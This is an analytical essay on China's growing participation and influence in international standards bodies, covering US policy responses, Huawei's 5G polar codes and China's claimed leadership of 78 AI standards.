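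Mary Saunders of ANSI said that China was doing more in ISO and IEC, but that her organisation did not see this as a threat to American influence or a step towards dominance. ANSI had encouraged China to take part, because the alternative was for China to write separate standards that did not reflect a global consensus.

Two other witnesses argued that American countermeasures had already done damage. In 2019 the Commerce Department had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to a foreign firm without a licence. The department's rules also covered technical information that engineers share in standards meetings. Andrew Updegrove, a standards lawyer, called the result a paradox. Some standards organisations said they complied with the rules, but American companies were not convinced and stayed away, while Huawei remained free to attend. The RISC-V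 Foundation, which maintains a widely used chip design standard, decided to leave the United States because its foreign members were uneasy about belonging to an American organisation. Alissa Cooper, a chief technology officer at Cisco, said she had seen such consequences first-hand.

Updegrove also opposed proposals to make standards organisations prove their commitment to democratic values. He asked why Brussels, Beijing or Moscow could not impose their own conditions if Washington could impose this one.

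The witnesses had a stake in the existing system, which companies run and ANSI coordinates, and from which Cisco benefits. The committee had a stake as well, since it oversees NIST, and Stevens criticised parts of a Senate bill that would have given the State Department and another Commerce Department agency oversight of American participation in telecommunications standards. Chinese ministries had just fought a similar battle over who would control standards in China. Still, the Huawei example does not depend on anyone's motives, since a measure meant to reduce a Chinese company's influence had removed its American competitors from standards discussions.

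The participants mostly wanted more support for NIST. A bipartisan bill would have increased its budget and created a five-year pilot programme of grants to help small businesses and universities attend standards meetings. Cooper also saw a use for a national strategy, as long as it guided research and left companies to decide how to standardise particular technologies.

### A cautious strategy and a louder warning

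The White House published its first standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies in May 2023. It called for more investment in research, wider participation in standards bodies, a larger trained workforce and fair, open procedures, and it kept the private sector in the lead. This was close to what Cooper and Saunders had asked for. The administration warned that "strategic competitors" were trying to tilt standards in their favour, but it did not propose to direct standards-setting as the Chinese state does.

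NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said more bluntly that month that China had "laid down the gauntlet" with China Standards 2035. This was a reasonable description of China's general ambition, but not of China Standards 2035 itself, a research project that had only produced advice. Locascio used the name without crediting Horizon Advisory, and so did the Commission, NIST and the House Republicans in their documents. The name was most useful as a slogan for attracting attention and money to standards, while policy followed the more cautious advice of 2022.

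### From 2025 to late 2026

Washington's more recent measures depend less on the framing of 2020. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not invoke China Standards 2035. In the plan, the administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The Commission had made a similar complaint in 2020, when it accused Beijing of promoting authoritarian norms for video surveillance. The administration told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in diplomatic and standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". It also told NIST to bring companies and researchers together to speed up national standards for AI in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture.

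In 2025 the Commission called for a stronger body to enforce export controls and sanctions, with direct access to a cabinet official or the President. The proposal concerns technology that reaches China and Russia illegally, not standards. But it could affect standards bodies if stricter enforcement again leaves American engineers unsure what they may discuss with Chinese colleagues.

A House committee reported the USA Act (H.R. 9326) to the full House in July 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

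## Whether a larger role in standards bodies gives Beijing control

Horizon Advisory's warning about lasting, coercive power depends on four steps. China has to take a larger part in standards bodies, those bodies have to approve its proposals, companies or governments have to use the approved standards, and Beijing has to gain power from their use. The evidence is strong for the first step but gets weaker with each later one.

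### More seats and more experts

In 2005 China took part in 465 of ISO's technical committees and subcommittees. By 2021, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise, it took part in 668, behind only the United Kingdom and Germany. It held 69 secretariats that year, slightly fewer than in 2016. SESEC's *Participation in ISO* counted 732 committees in November 2021 and ranked China first. Later counts are more consistent with SESEC's figure, though both sources describe a large role.

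Rühlig gave newer figures in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), testimony to the same congressional commission that had heard de La Bruyère. The most recent figures come from SESEC's webinar *China Standardization* (2026), which used numbers from Li Aixian, a former vice-president of the China National Institute of Standardization.

| Date | ISO committees China takes part in | China's secretariats | Source |
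|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 668 (third) | 69 (sixth) | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| May 2023 | 746 (first) | 78 (fifth) | Rühlig |
| March 2025 | 778 (first) | 90 (third) | Clingendael |
| Early 2026 | 99 per cent of technical work | 104 (fourth) | SESEC |

China's rank fell in 2026 even though its number of secretariats rose, probably because the figure of 104 includes IEC, where China held 14 secretariats in 2023 and Japan held more. China's total is still growing. By mid-September 2026, it had taken on 14 new chairs and secretariats in ISO and IEC that year, according to TMTPost's *今年1至8月中国牵头制定国际标准214项* (2026).

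Holding a secretariat seems to give a country more influence over standards. Rühlig cites research which found that China had recommended half of the standards published in 2019 and 2020 that came from working groups with a Chinese secretariat, compared with about a quarter overall. The difference may reflect control of the agenda, but countries also tend to seek secretariats in fields where their companies are already active. China's share of ISO's leadership posts was 24.1 per cent in metallic materials and 0.8 per cent in health, environmental and medical equipment.

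According to Li, more than 14,000 Chinese experts work on ISO standards, the most of any country. They can draft and comment, but China still has one vote in an ISO ballot. Li also listed limited global influence among China's weaknesses. The country had too few people who combined technical knowledge with language skills and an understanding of governance, and the United States had held senior ISO posts eight times as often.

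China is much stronger in ITU-T. According to Rühlig, the number of Chinese member organisations there grew from 15 in late 2012 to 100 in 2023, and Chinese organisations submitted 54.4 per cent of all study group contributions in 2021.

### Winning approval

China submitted 318 proposals for international standards in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai's *市场监管总局：我国国际标准转化率保持在95%以上* (2026). But a proposal needs support from engineers at rival companies and in other countries, and Wilson argued that American policymakers had "mistaken quantity for quality". She thought some Chinese submissions were very good and others were not really standards contributions.

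Subsidies help explain the unevenness. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang district offered companies up to 30,000 yuan, then less than $5,000, for contributing to an international standard, and Rühlig found offers of up to 1 million yuan elsewhere. A company paid for each item has a reason to split one proposal into several, though caps on the payments limit this. Sheehan and Feldgoise report that the large number of weak proposals has led some American companies to withdraw from bodies such as ITU-T. The subsidies may therefore help China get more proposals approved in ITU-T but make those approvals less valuable.

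State money increases China's influence more when it pays for a good first draft. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that the people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard, and paying engineers to write them doesn't necessarily break any rule. The quality of China's proposals has also improved. According to Rühlig, China had proposed 11 Internet of Things standards in ISO and IEC by March 2019, of which almost half had been approved and none rejected.

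Coordinated voting is a more serious charge. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a 2021 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings were instructed to vote for Huawei's proposal. They call this a blatant violation of the rules. Clingendael also says European and other practitioners have reported aligned votes.

To judge how common such abuses are, Sheehan and Feldgoise read the replies that 15 private American organisations, most of them industry associations, had sent to NIST for its study of Chinese influence. One organisation described an instance of undue influence by Chinese participants, and two more asserted that the problem existed. Sheehan and Feldgoise warn that others may have kept quiet because they feared a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington, in which case the replies would understate the problem. American standards professionals told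 them in private, where fear of publicity should have mattered less, that manipulation was the exception. But these professionals, like Wilson and the trade associations, belong to an industry that wants to keep the current system.

Analysts disagree about where a voting bloc would be most useful. Sheehan and Feldgoise say that reports of bloc voting tend to come from bodies with government members, such as the ITU. Rühlig thinks a large country gains more from coordination in bodies that do not give each country one vote. One such body is 3GPP, where companies vote, but its 71 per cent threshold would make it much easier for a Chinese bloc to stop a rival's proposal than to pass its own.

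China has also lost important contests. Soon after Wi-Fi became an international standard, China proposed an alternative called WAPI, which offered weaker privacy. It failed, partly because China would not release the security algorithm. Huawei's "New IP" failed too. According to Rühlig, its supporters took the idea to the ITU after the Internet Engineering Task Force had rejected it, and a limited version later appeared in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. A proposal's supporters can try several bodies and may need only one to accept it.

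### Whether anyone uses an approved standard

Sheehan and Feldgoise say the most important protection against manipulation is companies' freedom to ignore a standard. They say the industry has ignored many ITU-T standards. Wilson points out that companies choose the standards that suit their products and change them as technology develops.

This protection is strongest when a standard is bad and few companies have adopted it, and much weaker once everyone else's equipment follows the standard. Sheehan and Feldgoise accept that a company would find it hard to abandon the industry's consensus on 5G, because its phones and base stations have to work with other firms' equipment.

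World trade rules favour international standards so that countries cannot use their own to shut out foreign goods, but these rules also give governments another way to make a voluntary standard compulsory. If China gets one of its domestic standards through ITU-T, where safeguards are weak, it can require every relevant product sold in China to meet that standard and defend the requirement as compliance with an international standard. A foreign company that had dismissed the standard as irrelevant would then have to redesign its product or leave the Chinese market.

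This is the strongest objection to the view that firms can ignore bad standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise, who describe the mechanism, write that China has used international standards to disguise protectionism, but they do not name a case. The mechanism also gives Beijing power mainly over its own market, since it does not oblige a buyer in Brazil to choose Chinese equipment. It could have some effect abroad because, as Rühlig notes, international standards are also used in trade agreements to determine which national exceptions are legitimate. A government that wanted a different rule might have to justify departing from a standard China had promoted.

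China can also spread its standards without going through an international body, by building infrastructure abroad. Rühlig considers this by far the most worrying development, and railways are his main example. Chinese lenders and builders offer a country finance, design and construction as a package, on condition that the line follows Chinese standards. Lines between Jakarta and Bandung, Abuja and Kaduna, Ethiopia and Djibouti, and China and Laos all use them. If only Chinese manufacturers make compatible signalling and other equipment, the country will depend on those manufacturers for decades. This supports the railway part of de La Bruyère's account of Africa.

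Outside railways, Sheehan and Feldgoise found few documented cases. By September 2019 China had signed 90 standards agreements with 52 countries and regions, but Chinese experts described such agreements as having "no substance". Rühlig reports that Turkmenistan registered 83 Chinese standards, which reportedly saved China's state oil company 15 per cent of its investment in a group of gas fields. This benefited a Chinese company, but it does not show that Turkmenistan became dependent.

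China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has since claimed wider use of Chinese standards. In SESEC's *Translation of SAMR Press Conference on Manufacturing Standardization* (2025), an official says that countries such as Chile, Ecuador and Nigeria have adopted 35 Chinese car standards, and that a joint committee is writing electricity standards for a 500-kilovolt grid in Laos. He does not say whether the three countries still accept cars built to other standards. If they do, their drivers can still buy Japanese or German cars. The grid in Laos is more like the railways, because a country cannot easily replace it.

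### What Beijing gains from use

Rühlig does not think China dominates international standards, and he sees its growing role as a natural result of its innovation. But he argues that influence won within the rules still brings royalties, lower costs and a say in the values that designers build into technology.

The royalties can be large. In 2017 the American chip company Qualcomm earned €5.2 billion from licensing its technology, more than a fifth of its revenue, and Nokia earned €1.65 billion. Setting the standard also leaves competitors with the cost of redesigning their products.

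Values are harder to measure. China once rejected a standard for typing Cantonese on Western keyboards, apparently because its leaders worried about what it would symbolise. Chinese editors also led work on all of ITU-T's standards for measuring smart-city performance. Cities use such measures to compare themselves, so the editors could influence how much security and data-sharing people come to see as normal.

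These advantages are real, but most fall well short of coercion. The owner of a standard-essential patent must license it to everyone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and courts enforce this. A Chinese company can therefore collect money from a rival but cannot simply refuse it a licence. Beijing is trying to gain more control over the price of licences. Rühlig says China's highest court has threatened heavy penalties against companies that take patent disputes elsewhere. Yet according to Li, the Chinese authorities believe the country lacks capability and commitment in the international contest over patent rules.

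Coercion is most plausible where a country relies on Chinese standards for critical infrastructure. Rühlig suggests that even an unspoken threat to a railway could make a government hesitate before challenging China's core interests, though he presents this as a risk, not an observed event. In such a case, China's leverage would also come from its loans and its control of spare parts, and would not require influence in ISO.

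### Huawei's polar codes and 5G

Huawei wanted 3GPP to adopt polar codes for 5G as a method of recovering data damaged in radio transmission. China had prepared for contests over standards by setting up a group in 2013 that brought together ministries, research institutes and technology companies. Rühlig says that such groups help Chinese participants coordinate but do not let the state dictate their priorities.

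The coordination seems to have worked at a 3GPP meeting in Reno. A Chinese academic whom Rühlig quotes recalled that "almost all Chinese companies coordinated tacitly" to support Huawei's code for the control channel, which carries the instructions that phones and base stations exchange. 3GPP adopted Huawei's code for that channel but chose a rival method, LDPC, for the channel that carries users' data.

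It did win a part of the standard that manufacturers cannot avoid, since a phone without the right control code cannot use a standard 5G network. Chinese companies as a whole also hold about a third of 5G's standard-essential patents, more than those of any other country, compared with an estimated 6 per cent for 4G in 2011. But counting patents exaggerates their weight. When Rühlig looked at indicators of technological relevance in the same database, China's 5G patents ranked as the least important among those of the leading 5G economies.

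The patents entitle Huawei to royalties, but they do not let Beijing turn off other countries' networks. Other manufacturers can build polar codes into their equipment under licence. Huawei's success in 3GPP also did not prevent the United States from restricting its supplies in 2019. When Bowen warned that Beijing might control access to 5G, he was describing dependence on Chinese equipment. A country can avoid that dependence by buying from Nokia or Ericsson, even though their equipment follows the same standard.

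### What China's 78 AI standards count

On 24 November 2026, SAMR announced that China had led the development of 78 international standards on artificial intelligence. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (Wang, 2026) names ISO and IEC as the bodies involved.

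Those bodies have not necessarily approved all 78 standards described as "led." *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (Wang and Cao, 2026) describes examples at very different stages. ISO or IEC had published the first part of a series on using AI to predict when machines need maintenance. A smart-city standard involving experts from 16 countries had only received approval to begin. Officials also promoted guidance on the risks of generative AI, which they described as a proposal. None of these reports gives the number of the 78 standards that are finished.

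CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) gives an earlier, lower count for the main ISO and IEC committee on AI. CESI is the Chinese institute that handles much of the country's work on AI standards. As of July 2025, China led nine of the committee's 81 standards, six of them published, while the European Union led 31 and the United States eight. An American chaired the committee. Some of the difference between nine and 78 may be growth, but SAMR evidently counted work in many other committees too. In 2024 the government aimed only to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024).

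China does dominate one part of ITU-T. CESI reported that it led 96 of the 100 standards in a group working on AI for multimedia. No other figure comes closer to showing numerical control, but companies are more likely to ignore ITU-T's standards than any other organisation's. These standards would matter more if Beijing made them compulsory for products sold in China.

There is little evidence about who uses the standards China has led. Sina's *我国牵头研制 29 项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026) reports a CESI official's claim that "relevant" EU institutions had adopted one of them, on data quality, as an important reference for checking whether AI systems comply with the rules. He did not name the institutions, and the claim comes only from the Chinese side. If it is true, a Chinese-led standard is influencing how Europe assesses AI. But members from other countries had to approve the text, and the standard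 does not let Beijing withhold anything from Europe.

Many of the AI standards that developers depend on came from companies rather than committees. CESI credits American firms with several, including CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and MCP, a protocol for connecting AI models to other software. Mattlin, Sinkkonen and Zhu, in *Strategic technology competition revisited*, argue that weaknesses in basic AI research still limit Chinese companies' ability to set standards through the market, except in specific applications. They also think rivalry with the United States has restricted what China can achieve through committees and governments.

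But they see new openings as Washington turns away from a rules-based order. Beijing is promoting standards based on open-source technology and directing more of its diplomacy at developing countries. SAMR is also having 78 of China's national AI standards translated into 12 languages; these are separate from the 78 international ones. If developers abroad build their products on Chinese technology, its specifications could spread as CUDA did, without showing up in counts of secretariats and approved proposals.
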